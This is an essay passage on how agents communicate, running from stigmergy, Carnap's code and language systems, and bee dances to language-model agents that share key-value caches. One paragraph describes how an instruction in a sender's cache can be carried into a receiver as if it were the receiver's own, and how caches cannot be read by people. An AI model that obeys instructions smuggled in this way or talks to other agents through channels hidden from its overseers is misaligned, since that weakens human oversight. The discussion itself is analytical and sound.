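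Werner describes agents that leave scents or drop pebbles. They react to a mark as they would to any other object, not as a message from anyone. He compares the environment to a program that the agents write for each other as they change it. An observer may say that a pebble means "inspected", but no agent needs to represent that meaning.

Werner considers such agents extremely limited. Even being able to report facts would not help them much if they could only react to the reports. A report that a bear is approaching the cave may be enough to make everybody run, but to hunt a mammoth, people have to form plans that fit together, which requires signals that change each other's intentions.

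Such signals don't require much grammar. In an example Werner takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a mason calls "Brick!" and his apprentice brings one. The apprentice has to know what a brick is and what to do when he hears the word, but he doesn't have to analyse a sentence. The call also isn't a statement that can be true or false.

Carnap explains when a grammar becomes necessary. A *code system*, such as a set of flag signals, lists the meaning of each message separately. A *language system* has rules for the parts of messages and for combining them. He builds the same small language both ways, with names for three cities and predicates for being large and having a harbour, which gives six possible sentences. The code needs one rule for each sentence. The language system also needs six rules, one for each of the five words and one for combining them.

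The language system needs fewer rules than a code once there is more to talk about. For ten panels that can each be in five conditions, it needs 16 rules, while a code needs 50. If the number of possible messages is unlimited, no list can cover them, so general rules are necessary.

But general rules don't always produce sentences. Gu discusses the dance of the honeybee, a favourite example of Morris's. The direction and duration of the dance vary with the location of the food, so other bees can find places that no bee has danced about before. Gu stresses that the dance and the nectar are in different places. A pebble, by contrast, conveys information only where it lies, so a robot at the other end of the wall learns nothing from it.

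Jia objects that Morris's threefold division does not fit signs such as gestures, Morse code and traffic signals, and notes that Morris dropped the division in the 1970s. Traffic lights are a poor example because red has a meaning and an effect on drivers, and there are rules for combining the lights. A driver who sees red and green together for the same lane will conclude that the signal is broken. Morse code also has rules for combining dots and dashes into letters. An isolated gesture is a better example, but Morris had already allowed for signs that belong to no system.

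### Sending internal states instead of text

Agents built on language models can also do without sentences in a more radical way, by sending each other their key-value caches. While a model reads a text, it stores numbers for each token at every stage of its network in this cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Normally, agent A turns its results into text, and agent B processes that text from the beginning. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that if A sends its cache instead, B can continue as if it had read A's context itself.

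*KVMARK* (2026) reports that, without additional training, this gives consistently more accurate results than text on problems in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. Other methods send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending the stored numbers from only one stage of the network. It also describes an earlier method, CIPHER, in which A sends a weighted average of the numerical representations of words. If A is undecided between "bolt" and "screw", it can send a mixture of the two instead of choosing one.

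These agents no longer exchange sentences, but they still depend on a strict format. In its experiments, *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one agent's cache to the cache of another agent's instructions. The tokens in both caches are numbered from 1, so the program has to renumber them as one continuous sequence. This is a rule about form, though not one found in English grammar.

The numbers must also represent the same things for both agents. *Agent Primitives* ensures this by using the same language model for every agent. Different models need an adapter that translates between their caches. An earlier adapter, Cache-to-Cache, translates token by token, so both models must have processed the same text, which agents with different tasks usually haven't.

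In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained an adapter, which translates numbers, to send a summary of what the receiver does not yet know. In early experiments with different contexts, it was 8.5 times as fast as communication by text. The number of exactly correct answers rose by 23%, and F1, a score that also gives credit for partly correct answers, rose by 7.5%. The adapter's training includes a condition similar to one in FIPA's semantics for `inform`, which requires that the sender not think the receiver already has an opinion on the matter.

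A cache has no performative, and the boundary between the two agents is less clear than with text. If A's context includes the instruction "Inspect the wall", B may continue as if the instruction were its own. This resembles the programmer's shortcut of writing "fetch bolt" directly into B's list of jobs, which Werner's separation of languages is meant to prevent. Sharing a cache is somewhat less drastic because B still combines it with its own instructions and can decline to act on what it has received. But B would need some way to tell which parts came from A.

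People can't read a cache the way they read a message, so *KVMARK* proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks if someone alters the cache on its way from A to B. The watermark can reveal tampering, but it doesn't help B's owner find out what A reported or requested.

### Which dependencies hold

These cases differ in what the agents need:

| Case | Rules of form | Reference | Change in the receiver |
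|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles | A pebble is present or absent | Only for an observer | The robot passes by |
| "Brick!" | One recognisable word | Bricks | The apprentice plans to bring one |
| Bee's dance | A general rule, without sentences | Food somewhere else | The other bees fly there |
| Shared cache | A strict numerical format | Whatever the models learned to represent | The receiver continues from the sender's context |
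| KQML message | A grammar | Whatever the content language and ontology define | Depends on the performative |

In every case, the receiver must be able to tell one signal from another, and the signal must affect what the receiver does or is prepared to do. Agents need a grammar in the usual sense only if they have too many messages to list and build those messages from separate signs. Syntax is therefore a foundation for KQML, but not for communication in general.

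Semantics depends only partly on pragmatics. A designer can define `panel-7` before any robot uses it, as Carnap says, but nobody would have grounds for saying that B understood the term if it never made any difference to what B did or was ready to do. Pragmatics also depends only partly on semantics. A signal can change what an agent does without referring to anything, as a pebble does, but to act on something absent, such as a bolt in the store, the agent needs a representation of it.

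Dialogue competence depends partly on the layers below it, because a conversation consists of messages and an agent must at least recognise a question as something to answer. But the agent doesn't have to understand the content of every message, since it can reply with FIPA's `not-understood`. Agents also use dialogue to fill gaps in those lower layers, by developing words in language games, voting on the definitions of performatives, and teaching each other new message forms in CBCL.

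They can't build everything this way, though, because even a vote on definitions requires a few signals that all the agents already understand alike.
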